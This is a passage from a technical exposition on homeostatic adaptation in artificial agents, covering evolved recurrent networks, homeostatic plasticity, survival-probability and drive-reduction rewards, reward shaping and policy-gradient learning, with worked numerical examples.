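Ashby's example of 1,000 parts shows how much a score can speed up a search. Suppose an observer can't tell which parts are working but learns how many are. A simple search changes one randomly chosen part at a time and keeps the change unless the number of working parts drops. If half the parts work at the start, this search needs about 13,600 trials to get them all working. Eleven rounds are enough when every part has its own signal, but this search needs only one number per trial and still takes far fewer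 than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials.

This advantage depends entirely on the score rising step by step. If the score stayed at zero until the last part was correct, the search would again depend on chance. Researchers often picture evolution as climbing a hill in a landscape where each location is a set of parameters and its height is their fitness. When nearby locations have similar heights, the search can climb through small improvements. Williams notes that when nearby heights are unrelated, the search becomes more like random sampling. The landscape is easy to draw for two parameters, but it is a much less reliable guide when there are hundreds.

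Flat regions have a more mixed effect. A population can drift across them without losing fitness and may reach a slope that a search accepting only improvements would have missed. It may also wander there for a long time, because no change affects the score.

### Networks that can saturate

Many evolved robots used a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, as their controller. "Recurrent" means that its connections can form loops, so that the network's present state depends on its past. Each neuron follows an equation of this form:

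$$\tau_i\,\frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ji}\, s(y_j+\theta_j) + I_i \qquad\qquad s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The activity of neuron $i$ is $y_i$, and $\tau_i$ sets how slowly it changes. The weight $w_{ji}$ sets the effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$, the bias $\theta_j$ shifts the point at which neuron $j$ responds, and $I_i$ is any input from the robot's sensors. A fully connected network of $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights, $n$ biases and $n$ time constants. The genetic algorithm has to find 80 numbers for eight neurons and 10,200 for a hundred.

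This equation differs from the homeostat's in two ways. The term $-y_i$ pulls every neuron back towards rest, and the function $s$ keeps each neuron's output between 0 and 1. The kind of instability that Gardner measured therefore can't make the activity grow without limit, however badly the weights are chosen.

Instead, it causes neurons to saturate. A neuron's output is close to 1 when its input is very large and close to 0 when its input is very negative. The curve is almost flat near both ends, so $s$ is about a hundred times less sensitive at an input of 6, for instance, than at an input of 0. A saturated neuron is stuck in one of these flat regions. Its output hardly changes with its input, so it contributes almost nothing to behaviour except a constant push on its neighbours.

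Saturation also hampers evolution. Mutating a weight that leads into a saturated neuron barely changes the neuron's output, so the robot behaves as before and its score stays the same. Larger networks are more prone to this because a neuron with more incoming connections tends to receive a larger total input, while the range of inputs it is sensitive to stays the same width. Williams describes genetic algorithms as the best way then available to set the parameters of these networks, but an unreliable one.

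### Di Paolo's robot with inverted vision

Biological neurons counteract saturation by adjusting their connections and excitability over long periods, which keeps their average activity near a preferred level. This process, called homeostatic plasticity, suggested a way to combine evolution with Ashby's ideas. Evolution would find the general design, and the network would retune itself during the robot's life.

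Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), tried this with a simulated robot that had to approach a long series of lights. When a neuron's activity went outside set limits, its connections could change until the activity came back within them. This is ultrastability applied to single neurons, except that an inherited rule replaces the random redraw. Di Paolo evolved the robots both to approach lights and to keep their neurons within limits.

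He then swapped the robots' left and right vision. Ashby had mentioned a human equivalent, a student using a microscope who must push the slide to the right to bring in an object that appears on the right. The student is clumsy at first but gets used to it in a few days. Di Paolo's robots at first lost their ability to approach lights. In most cases the disruption also drove neurons outside their limits, which freed their connections to change. After a long period of poor performance, the robots recovered the behaviour. They also eventually adapted when Di Paolo drastically changed the strength of their sensors or motors.

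Bringing the neurons back within their limits probably restored light-seeking, even though the limits don't refer to light, because evolution had selected for both together and the surviving robots' neurons tended to stay within their limits only when the robot was reaching lights. That link could break. A network might settle into a state in which every neuron is within its limits and the robot drives in circles. The neurons' activities were also not essential variables in the sense that food or battery charge is. There is evidence that internal regulation can trigger useful relearning in a small network on a simple task, but Di Paolo called the results preliminary.

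### Did self-regulation make larger networks possible?

Williams asked whether homeostatic plasticity makes CTRNNs better suited to evolution. The plasticity rules included one that scaled a neuron's incoming weights and one that shifted its bias. Both pushed the neuron back towards the range where its output is sensitive to input.

In random networks, homeostatic plasticity made neurons more sensitive to their inputs, helped signals travel further through the network, and made rhythmic activity more common, which is useful for a robot with legs. Regulation had blocked signals in the simulated homeostat because each unit had to keep its output within a narrow band at every moment. Homeostatic plasticity keeps a neuron's activity near a preferred level over a long period, so the neuron can respond freely in the meantime.

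Williams tested whether self-regulation helped evolution by evolving simulated agents to catch falling objects or tell shapes apart. The comparisons included networks that regulated themselves throughout life, networks that did so only during early development, and ordinary networks without plasticity. Regulation helped evolution in some respects and harmed it in others.

A rule that rescues neurons from saturation could plausibly help or hinder the search. It can help because mutations have more effect on neurons that aren't saturated. But the rule also keeps changing the weights after birth, so the controller being scored differs somewhat from the one in the genotype, and the rule may cancel useful mutations as well as harmful ones. Making individual neurons more responsive therefore doesn't guarantee that the fitness landscape as a whole becomes easier to search.

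The networks in this line of work stayed small. Around 1999, evolutionary roboticists built a controller with 12 neurons and 144 connections for the Khepera, a small wheeled robot. They slowed the growth of the genotype by encoding rules for changing the connections instead of a fixed strength for each. Evolution then has fewer numbers to find, but the rules still have to produce good behaviour within the robot's lifetime.

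### One score for a whole life

The remaining problem is that the genetic algorithm reduces a robot's lifetime, which may include thousands of decisions, some good and some disastrous, to a single fitness score. If a robot reaches nine lights and then gets stuck in a corner, its score is lower than it might have been, but the score doesn't show that the corner was the reason or which connections steered the robot into it. Luck also affects the score. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over several lifetimes, but each evaluation then takes several times as long.

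For illustration, breeding a population of 100 controllers for 500 generations uses 50,000 lifetimes, even with only one trial per controller. If each lifetime lasted the 60,000 steps that the four-legged animal can live, evolution would take three billion steps, twenty times as many as that animal needed for its training. Computers can run many lifetimes in parallel, but a physical robot with one battery can't.

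More parameters also make each mutation less likely to be useful. Williams describes a common form of mutation that moves the whole genotype a short distance in a random direction. On a smooth slope with $d$ parameters, typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of that step lies along the line of steepest improvement, and it can make the score better or worse. This fraction is about 11% for the 80 parameters of an eight-neuron network and about 0.5% for the 35,000 parameters of the four-legged animal, where a small amount of noise in the score is enough to hide its effect. Later evolution strategies did train much larger networks, by combining the scores of many random variations to estimate the best direction to move.

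## Turning survival into a reward

A genetic algorithm scores a robot once per lifetime, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, and it isn't obvious how to derive one from survival. If an agent received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive, it would get the same reward whether it was well fed or about to starve, and it would learn of its mistakes only by dying. The survival-probability reward, which comes from probability theory, and the drive-reduction reward, which comes from the psychology of motivation, both change as the danger grows. The two are closely related.

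### From a chance of survival to a sum of rewards

Yoshida starts with an alive flag, $A_t$, which is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 once it is dead. A living agent's chance of surviving to the next step depends on its current state $s_t$, which includes its internal reserves. Yoshida assumes that this chance is never exactly zero and that the agent or its body knows it. The chance of surviving a given series of states is the product of the chances at each step. For example, an agent with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 over three steps has a 0.648 chance of surviving all three.

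The agent can't fix its series of states in advance, because luck affects where food appears and what its actions do. The chance that a policy $\pi$ keeps it alive for $T$ steps is therefore an average of this product over all the series of states that might follow:

$$P(\text{alive for } T \text{ steps}\mid\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(A_{t+1}=1\mid s_t)\right]$$

Reinforcement learning adds rewards together, whereas this formula multiplies probabilities. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, but it matters whether one averages before or after taking the logarithm. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

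$$\log P(\text{alive for } T \text{ steps}\mid\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log P(A_{t+1}=1\mid s_t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the quantity the agent ought to maximise. It is also a sum with one term per step, which is what a reinforcement learning algorithm needs. Each term becomes a reward:

$$r_t=\log P(A_{t+1}=1\mid s_t)$$

This reward is 0 when survival is certain and negative otherwise. It is -0.01 when the agent has a 99% chance of surviving the step, -0.69 when the chance is 50%, and -6.9 when it is 0.1%.

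Yoshida's longer derivation of the bound also gives the size of the gap between its two sides. The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the lives the policy generally produces with the lives of the agents that survive. The gap is larger when the survivors were unusually lucky than when their lives were typical.

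The same derivation yields a procedure in which the agent alternates between two stages. It first looks for a policy that makes survival more likely without departing too far from its current policy, then adopts that policy. If the agent carries out both stages exactly, the bound never falls. But doing so requires a model of the world, which a learning agent usually lacks, so Yoshida has the agent maximise the sum of rewards directly.

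### Food, poison and a battery

Yoshida tested the reward in a 3 × 3 grid. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or eat what is in its cell. It has a battery with a level $E$ between 0 and 100, which falls by 1 at every step. The grid contains two objects, a food that adds 5 to the battery and a poison. An object moves to a new position when the agent eats it, and the poison also moves at random about once in a hundred steps. The agent sees where both objects are but doesn't know at first which is which.

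The chance of surviving a step is

$$P(A_{t+1}=1\mid s_t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}\right)$$

and half of this if the agent has just eaten poison. The table gives some of the resulting rewards.

| State | Chance of surviving the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at 60 | 100% | 0 |
| Battery at 40 | 67% | −0.40 |
| Battery at 40, just after poison | 34% | −1.09 |
| Battery at 100 | 20% | −1.60 |
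| Battery at 0 | 3% | −3.60 |

The agent never receives a positive reward for eating. If it eats when its battery is at 40, the level rises to 44 (5 gained and 1 spent), and the penalty for each step falls from 0.40 to 0.26. If it eats at 60, the penalty rises slightly. An agent that never ate would more likely than not be dead after 14 steps.

Yoshida trained the agent with Sarsa(λ), which keeps a table estimating the discounted return for each combination of observation and action and corrects the estimates after each step. Each episode began with the battery at 60 and ended when the agent died. After every 1,000 episodes, Yoshida froze the table and tested the agent in another 1,000. The median survival time rose with training, whereas an agent that acted at random could not survive beyond 25 steps. The agents ate more food after training than before, and the median number of poisonous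 objects they ate was zero.

The average battery level at death was close to the ideal of 60. This indicates success because the agents had mostly stopped starving and were dying from the small risks that remain near that level. Even at 5 points from 60, an agent has a 2.5% chance of dying at each step.

This is a fair test of whether the reward can teach regulation, because the agent had to connect two unlabelled objects with changes in its own state. But foraging is easy here, because food is seldom more than a few steps away. The agent typically takes about three steps to reach and eat an item, so it can easily gain energy faster than it spends it.

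### The safest policy need not earn the most reward

Because the reward comes from a lower bound, a policy with a higher total reward may have a lower chance of survival. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The first gives it a 50% chance of surviving. The second gives it a 99% chance in good weather and a 10% chance in bad weather, and the two kinds of weather are equally likely.

The weather-dependent path is safer overall, because its average chance of survival is (0.99 + 0.10)/2 = 0.545. But its expected reward is the average of log 0.99 and log 0.10, which is −1.16, while the reward for the other path is log 0.5, or −0.69. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore take the path with the 50% chance. The weather-dependent path has the same expected reward as a path with a fixed 31% chance of survival.

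The gap in Yoshida's derivation accounts for the difference. The logarithm of 0.545 is −0.61, so the bound is 0.55 too low. Half of the agents that set out on the weather-dependent path had good weather, compared with about 91% of those that survived it. The divergence between these two weather distributions is also 0.55.

Over ten such choices with independent weather, these small differences would add up, and an agent that always took the weather-dependent path would be 2.4 times as likely to survive as one that maximised reward. In an extreme case, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a state where death is certain would have an expected reward of minus infinity, so the chance of survival has to stay above zero at every step.

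The bound is close when a policy's possible lives are about equally safe, as they probably are for a well-trained agent in the small grid. It is less reliable in a world with rare disasters. One could argue that the resulting caution is desirable in a robot, but the robot would then be maximizing something other than its chance of survival.

Yoshida's experiment also departs from the derivation by discounting future rewards. The bound gives all $T$ steps equal weight, but the learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 14 steps ahead counted about half as much as an immediate one. Yoshida notes that many studies train with a discounted sum and then judge performance by the total or average reward.

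### Paying for a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2011), in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, began instead with Hull's idea that an outcome rewards an animal by reducing a need. They define drive as

$$D(H)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h_i^*-h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

where $h_i$ is the level of essential variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $N$ is the number of essential variables. One raises each deviation to the power $n$, adds the results and takes the $m$-th root. The sum of squared deviations in the four-legged animal has $n=2$ and $m=1$. In these symbols, the drive-reduction reward is

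$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

When $n=4$ and $m=2$, the drive from a single need is the square of its deviation. A meal that reduces hunger from 3 units to 2 gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, while the same meal gives only 4 − 1 = 3 when it reduces hunger from 2 units to 1. If thirst also has a deviation of 3, the first meal lowers the drive from √(81 + 81) = 12.7 to √(16 + 81) = 9.8. Its reward falls to about 2.9 because much of the drive now comes from thirst, which food does not reduce.

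Keramati and Gutkin chose this form to match what animals do. Rats press a lever more times for food when the portion is larger or they have gone longer without eating. A strong need also makes animals less interested in outcomes that satisfy other needs; hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour. The exponents determine which of these patterns appear.

| Exponents | Hunger 3 to 2 | Hunger 2 to 1 | Hunger 3 to 2, with thirst at 3 |
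|---|---|---|---|
| $n=4$, $m=2$ | 5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| $n=2$, $m=1$ (sum of squares) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| $n=2$, $m=2$ (ordinary distance) | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| $n=3$, $m=4$ | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

With the sum of squares, thirst has no effect on the reward for food. With ordinary distance, if food is the only need, a starving animal gets no more reward from a meal than a slightly hungry one. The last row meets the condition in the 2011 paper, $m>n>2$, but there the hungrier animal gets less reward from its meal, the opposite of the intended effect. The condition is evidently a misprint. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper gives $n>m>1$, which produces all the patterns.

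The drive also makes the agent avoid risk. With $n=4$ and $m=2$ again, an animal 3 units short of food gets a reward of 5 from a certain meal of 1 unit. An even chance of 2 units or nothing provides the same amount of food on average, but its average reward is only 4, since the two outcomes give rewards of 8 and 0. In a simulation with two compartments that supplied equal energy on average, Keramati and Gutkin's agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

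Earlier models usually multiplied a fixed reward by the level of deprivation. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* reports that Konidaris and Barto used drives between 0 and 1, weighted by coefficients that changed over time to show which need had priority.

Keramati and Gutkin show that the multiplied reward is a straight-line approximation to drive reduction. It works for small meals but fails for large ones. At a hunger of 3, where the squared drive has a slope of 6, the approximation gives a 1-unit meal a reward of 6 instead of 5. It gives a 7-unit meal a reward of 42, but that meal would overshoot the set point by 4, so the true drive reduction is 9 − 16 = −7. An agent trained on the approximation would have no reason to stop at a reasonable portion. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing whether animals also find a very large portion less rewarding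 than a moderate one.

### Why collecting reward keeps the deviation small

It isn't obvious that an agent paid for reducing its drive will keep its drive low. It might let the drive rise in order to earn more by reducing it again. The proof that discounting prevents this takes a few lines. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$ and consider the first three discounted rewards:

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)$$

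Each intermediate drive appears twice. $D_1$ is subtracted in full and then added back with the smaller weight $\gamma$, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. In the same way, $D_2$ leaves $-(1-\gamma)\gamma D_2$. If the agent lives for ever and its drive stays bounded, collecting terms gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tD_{t+1}$$

Because the agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$ and $1-\gamma$ is positive, a policy maximizes the left-hand side exactly when it minimizes the discounted sum of future drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, but the infinite version doesn't need that restriction.

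The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so the total reward is the present drive $D_0$ minus a weighted average of all future drives. Since drive is never negative, the total can't exceed $D_0$. An agent that lets itself go hungry to eat a large meal later loses more reward while getting hungry than it regains by eating.

An example shows the effect of the discount factor. Suppose drive is the squared deviation, and one agent's deviation goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 while another's goes from 3 to 5 to 2 to 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the direct route earns 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 8.51 and the detour earns −16 + 18.9 + 3.24 = 6.14. With $\gamma=1$, both earn 9, because the intermediate drives cancel and leave only the starting drive minus the final one. An undiscounted agent would have no reason to avoid the detour even if a deviation of 5 brought it close to death.

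Discounting also makes the order of events matter. Suppose an animal with a deviation of 2 will undergo two changes, one moving it 1 unit closer to the set point and the other moving it 1 unit further away. With $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted reward is 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 if the improvement comes first and −5 + 4.5 = −0.5 if it comes second. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals offered such a pair will choose the improvement first, which an experiment could test.

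They also state that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, but this is only partly right. Hyperbolic weights, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, fall quickly at first and more slowly later. With these, the same cancellation leaves the future drives with weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The new weights are positive, so the agent still has reason to keep its drive low. But they fall faster than the original weights, so the agent isn't minimising deviations discounted in the same way as its rewards. The discounting matches exactly only when each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, as with $\gamma$.

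### The same goal with earlier feedback

A designer could leave out the subtraction and penalize the agent at each step by an amount equal to its current drive. According to the equation above, this penalty and the drive-reduction reward have the same best policy as long as the agent stays alive. Reward shaping explains the difference between them.

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. Careless additions can change what the agent ought to do. A robot that earns a bonus for approaching a door may walk back and forth to collect it repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of addition is always safe. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

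$$\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each step. Whatever the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, it gives back when it leaves, so the best policy stays the same.

If the potential is minus the drive, the addition becomes $D_t-\gamma D_{t+1}$, and the drive-reduction reward splits into two parts:

$$D_t-D_{t+1}=\underbrace{-(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}}_{\text{penalty for deviation}}+\underbrace{D_t-\gamma D_{t+1}}_{\text{shaping}}$$

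The drive-reduction reward is a small penalty for deviation plus a shaping term that doesn't change the optimal policy. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin credit a 2024 paper with relating the homeostatic reward to reward shaping.

The two versions give feedback at different times. Suppose the four-legged animal is 0.6 short of one nutrient and 0.2 short of the other. A meal of the scarcer nutrient lowers its drive from 0.40 to 0.29, and the drive-reduction reward gives the animal 0.11 at that step. Under the penalty alone, with $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty at each step falls from about 0.0040 to 0.0029. If nothing else changed, these reductions would also add up to 0.11, but they would be spread over hundreds of steps. During those steps the animal turns, stumbles and perhaps meets other food, so a learning algorithm would have difficulty tracing the improvement back to the meal.

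Yoshida recognised a similar limitation in 2016, writing that the survival-probability reward is fundamental to survival but may not be the best one for fast learning. Yoshida cited the shaping theorem as evidence that rewards with the same best policy can differ in how quickly agents learn from them.

### Drive as a negative log-probability

Apart from the poison, the grid's survival-probability reward is $-(E-60)^2/1000$. This is minus a squared deviation with a scale factor, so it is minus a drive. In general, if one defines drive as

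$$D(s)=-\log P(A_{t+1}=1\mid s)$$

then the survival-probability reward charges the agent its drive at each step, and the drive-reduction reward adds shaping to that charge. For an agent that never dies, the two have the same best policy. In the grid, an agent that ate at a battery level of 40 would earn +0.144 immediately under drive reduction, instead of merely paying less at later steps.

Keramati and Gutkin relate drive to a different probability. They propose that evolution has confined each species to a limited range of internal states, and that the probability density of finding an animal in state $H$ is proportional to $e^{-D(H)}$. Drive is then, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of this density. That negative logarithm is called surprise, and some theories of the brain hold that organisms minimise it. The drive-reduction reward is the difference between two values of drive,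 so the constant cancels.

Yoshida's probability is the chance of surviving a step from a given state, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's describes how often animals of a species occupy that state. A harmless state may be rare because animals seldom have a reason to enter it, so its surprise would be high even though it poses little danger. Survival probability therefore seems the better guide for a designer who wants a machine to last.

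*Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (Hulme, Morville and Gutkin, 2019) reviews the wider family of theories. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin cite it for the argument that the drive function has properties compatible with survival-probability curves in ecology. This compatibility supports the drive's general shape, lowest at the set point and rising on either side, but doesn't determine the exponents.

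### What death costs the agent

The comparison so far is for an agent that stays alive. In training, death usually ends the episode, and reinforcement learning algorithms normally count all later rewards as zero. Whether zero is better or worse for the agent than staying alive depends on the rewards it would have received.

If an agent is penalized at every step by the size of its drive, dying quickly can be better for it than living with moderate hunger, because death ends the penalties. With $\gamma=0.99$, staying at a drive of 0.40 forever gives a total discounted penalty of 40. If the agent could instead raise its drive to 1 and die within 50 steps, the total would be at most 39.5. An agent that can easily find food will do better still by eating, so the danger is greatest early in training, when it hasn't yet learned how.

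Under the drive-reduction reward, zero means that the drive has stopped changing. Suppose the agent dies on arriving at drive $D_w$ after $w$ steps. Its total reward is

$$D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-2}\gamma^tD_{t+1}-\gamma^{w-1}D_w$$

The last term equals what the agent would lose by staying at $D_w$ forever, so death counts the same as an endless life at the final deviation. An animal that goes from a drive of 0.40 to 1 and dies loses 0.60, while one that stays at 0.40 loses nothing, so an animal no longer gains by dying early.

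This works well when agents die only at large deviations. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues end an episode when the four-legged animal leaves its viability zone or reaches the time limit. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) does the same for an agent with one energy level and a limit of 2,000 steps. Neither study adds a separate penalty for death. The time limit does little harm, since an agent stopped in good condition is scored as though it stayed in that condition.

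Even so, the reward doesn't always make death the worst outcome. The four-legged animal's viability zone is a square, while states of equal drive lie on circles around the set point. An animal that dies with one nutrient at its limit and the other at its set point has a final drive of 1. An animal that stays alive with both nutrients 0.8 below their set points has a drive of 1.28, so the reward ranks its outcome below the first animal's death. A drive with the same value all along the boundary would fix this, as would a sufficiently large penalty for dying.

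The reward fails more seriously when something kills the agent without moving its essential variables. Poison in Yoshida's grid halves the chance of survival but doesn't affect the battery. Suppose an agent received the drive-reduction reward for battery level alone. If it died of poison with its battery near 60, it would score as though it had stayed near the ideal level forever. A living agent would score slightly worse, because its battery rises and falls as it eats and spends energy. The agent would therefore have a slight reason to eat poison. The survival-probability reward accounts for the danger directly by subtracting 0.69 for each dose.

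But when an episode ends at death, that reward can favor actions that make survival less likely. Yoshida's derivation sums the reward over all $T$ steps as though the agent had survived each one, whereas in the experiment the episode ended at death, with no extra penalty. Under the experiment's rule, an agent that must soon pass through a step with a 1% chance of survival will lose 4.6 there. If it first eats poison, it loses 0.69, but half the time it dies before reaching the dangerous step and avoids the 4.6 loss. Ignoring discounting, its expected loss falls to about 3.0, while its chance of surviving both steps falls from 1% to 0.5%. With the full sum from the derivation, the poison would only add to its losses. In the grid, where episodes started at the ideal battery level and food was plentiful, the agents seldom had reason to face such a choice.

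Keramati and Gutkin considered how an animal can learn to avoid states that it can't survive visiting. They simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point and could move its internal state up or down by 1 unit on each trial. At first it chose at random, so a long run in one direction was unlikely, and each time it returned to states it had already visited, it was less likely to repeat moves away from the set point. Over a million trials it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 simulated agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

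The pattern held even without discounting, where the proof no longer applies, so a learner can behave sensibly even when its formal objective doesn't require it. But this agent could move its internal state at will, and that state didn't drift towards danger on its own. The four-legged animal's nutrients fall at every step, so random behaviour leads to starvation unless the animal happens to run into enough food. Until it has learned to walk to food, it can't deliberately restore its nutrients before they run out.

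### Which reward works better in practice

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared reward definitions from earlier studies by testing them in a simulated agent that controlled its body through continuous motor commands. The reward based on the difference in drive performed best. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi again looked for the most effective reward setting in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (2023), where they applied deep reinforcement learning to agents with many inputs and continuous movement.

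The 2021 result fits the shaping argument that agents learn faster from a reward that changes as soon as they eat. Different treatment of death may also have contributed, since untrained agents die often. The comparison is evidence about what agents learn from each reward with limited training. It doesn't show that drive reduction is a better definition of survival, and the poison example suggests it can be a worse one.

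Later agents from the same line of research multiply the drive-reduction reward by 100. In Yoshida's 2025 task, the agent loses 0.05 units of energy at each decision and gains 0.12 if it finds food. When its energy is 0.5 below the set point, it gets a reward of 6.5 for finding food and −5.25 for finding none. At the set point, the reward is −0.49 if it eats and −0.25 if it doesn't, so it does slightly better by not eating.

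Multiplying the homeostatic reward by 100 doesn't change the best policy if it is the only reward, but it gives homeostasis more weight against any other term. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues also subtract small penalties for tilting the body and using the joints, to make training easier. If all eight joints used a torque of 1, the effort penalty would be 0.004 per step, or about 2.7 over the 670 steps that one meal sustains. A meal adds 11 to the reward when the animal is 0.6 short of one nutrient and 0.2 short of the other, but only 1 when it makes up a shortage of 0.1 and the other nutrient is at its set point. These penalties aren't shaping terms, so they can change the best policy. At that level of effort, an animal close to its set point might do better to move less and let its reserves fall a little.

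With either reward, the value of an action depends on the agent's internal state as well as its surroundings, so the agent has more situations to learn about. Yoshida's grid has only nine cells and divides the battery into 20 levels. Combined with the positions of the agent and the two objects and a signal for what the agent has just eaten, this gives 38,880 possible observations. With five actions for each, a table of action values needs 194,400 entries. A second need, also divided into 20 levels, would raise this to almost 3.9 million.

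Keramati and Gutkin wrote in 2011 that the size of the combined state space makes learning "rather impossible in practice". They suggested replacing the table of state values with a function that estimates them from fewer parameters. Yoshida soon extended the survival-probability reward to agents with visual input, which have too many possible states for such a table.

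## What learning by gradients changes

The agent in Yoshida's grid had to learn each entry of its table separately, so what it learned about eating in one band of battery levels did not carry over to the next. A neural network replaces the table with a formula whose parameters affect behaviour in every state, so one experience can change how the agent acts in states it has never met. This is called function approximation. The homeostat redrew its parameters at random, whereas policy-gradient methods decide how to change each parameter by calculating whether raising it would make a successful action more likely.

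### One update in a hungry animal

From a batch of $N$ steps, a policy-gradient method estimates the best direction of change as

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\bigl(G_t-V(o_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. $G_t$ is the discounted return that followed, and $V(o_t)$ is the return the agent expected. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast the log-probability rises as each parameter rises. The method multiplies $\hat g$ by a learning rate and adds the result to $\theta$. This changes every parameter to make the action more likely if the return was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower.

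Suppose the energy-and-water animal must choose between food and water, and its policy has only two weights:

$$P(\text{food})=s(\theta_1 e+\theta_2 u)$$

The animal is short of energy by $e$ and of water by $u$, and $s$ is the S-shaped curve from the recurrent networks. Both weights start at 0, so the animal is equally likely to choose food or water. Suppose $e$ is 0.6 and $u$ is 0.2. Food would lower the drive by 0.11 and water by 0.03, so the expected reduction is 0.07, ignoring everything after this one choice.

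The animal happens to choose food, and the outcome is 0.04 better than expected. For this curve, the log-probability of food rises with each weight at a rate of $1-P(\text{food})$ times the weight's input. That rate is 0.30 for $\theta_1$ and 0.10 for $\theta_2$. With a learning rate of 10, which is large because the rewards are small, $\theta_1$ rises by 0.12 and $\theta_2$ by 0.04. The animal will now choose food in this state 52% of the time. If it had chosen water, the outcome would have been 0.04 worse than expected, and both weights would have risen by the same amounts.

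The update also changes what the animal does in states it hasn't visited, in this case for the worse. If the shortages are swapped, the animal should choose water, but it now chooses food 51.2% of the time. Suppose it meets that state next and happens to choose water. The outcome is 0.041 better than expected, and the second update brings the weights to about 0.08 and −0.09. After two experiences, the animal leans towards food when hungry and towards water when thirsty, though only by about one percentage point each way.

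The backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the layers of the four-legged animal's network and finds all 35,000 rates of change, using a few times the computation needed to run the network once.

### Credit before the meal

The formula above needs the return, which the animal learns only after the fact. A value function removes most of the wait. It is a prediction, usually made by a second network, of the discounted return from the present situation. Once the agent has one, it can judge a single step by how the prediction changed:

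$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t)$$

If the animal is 100 steps from a meal worth 0.11 and $\gamma=0.99$, an accurate value function predicts about 0.040, ignoring the slow loss of nutrients on the way. If the animal takes one step as planned, $\delta_t$ is zero. If it stumbles and adds ten steps to the walk, $\delta_t$ is about −0.004. The policy can change in response to this error at once, five seconds before the animal eats. The error also corrects the value function, so the prediction of food spreads backwards from the meal to the places that lead to it.

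Yoshida and colleagues noted in 2025 that most homeostatic learners had chosen actions by their predicted return, as the Sarsa(λ) agent in the grid does. They added that policy gradients with a value network could also be readily applied.

Early in training, the value function is wrong nearly everywhere, so updating the policy from it will move the policy in the wrong direction. Large updates are also risky because the batch of experience came from the old policy and gives little information about what a very different policy would encounter. If one oversized step makes the animal fall over, the next batch it learns from will consist of falls.

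PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, limits the step. Let $\rho_t$ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. PPO adjusts the parameters to raise the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t\,\delta_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\delta_t\bigr)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho_t$ between the two limits, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. (In practice $\delta_t$ is usually an average over several steps.) If the old policy chose food half the time and food did better than expected, PPO gains from raising that probability to 0.60 but gains nothing beyond it. If food did worse, the gain stops at 0.40. This removes the incentive for a large change without strictly forbidding one, since updates aimed at other states can still push the probability further.

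### What each method learns from a life

| | Homeostat | Genetic algorithm | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | One alarm when a variable leaves its limits | One score per lifetime | One error per step |
| Response | Random new weights | Random mutations of high scorers | A calculated change to every parameter |
| What it keeps | Nothing of the failed setting | The parents' parameters | Everything, with small corrections |

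Over a full life of 60,000 steps, the four-legged animal would give a genetic algorithm one fitness score and a policy gradient 60,000 errors. These numbers overstate the policy gradient's advantage, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and their errors are largely redundant. The more important difference is that the gradient learner can work out how to adjust each parameter. An error is a single number, like a fitness score, and doesn't by itself show which parameter was responsible, but the learner can use its own network to calculate how each parameter affected the action. It doesn't need a model of food, legs or floor for this, because the measured reward already reflects the effects of the environment.

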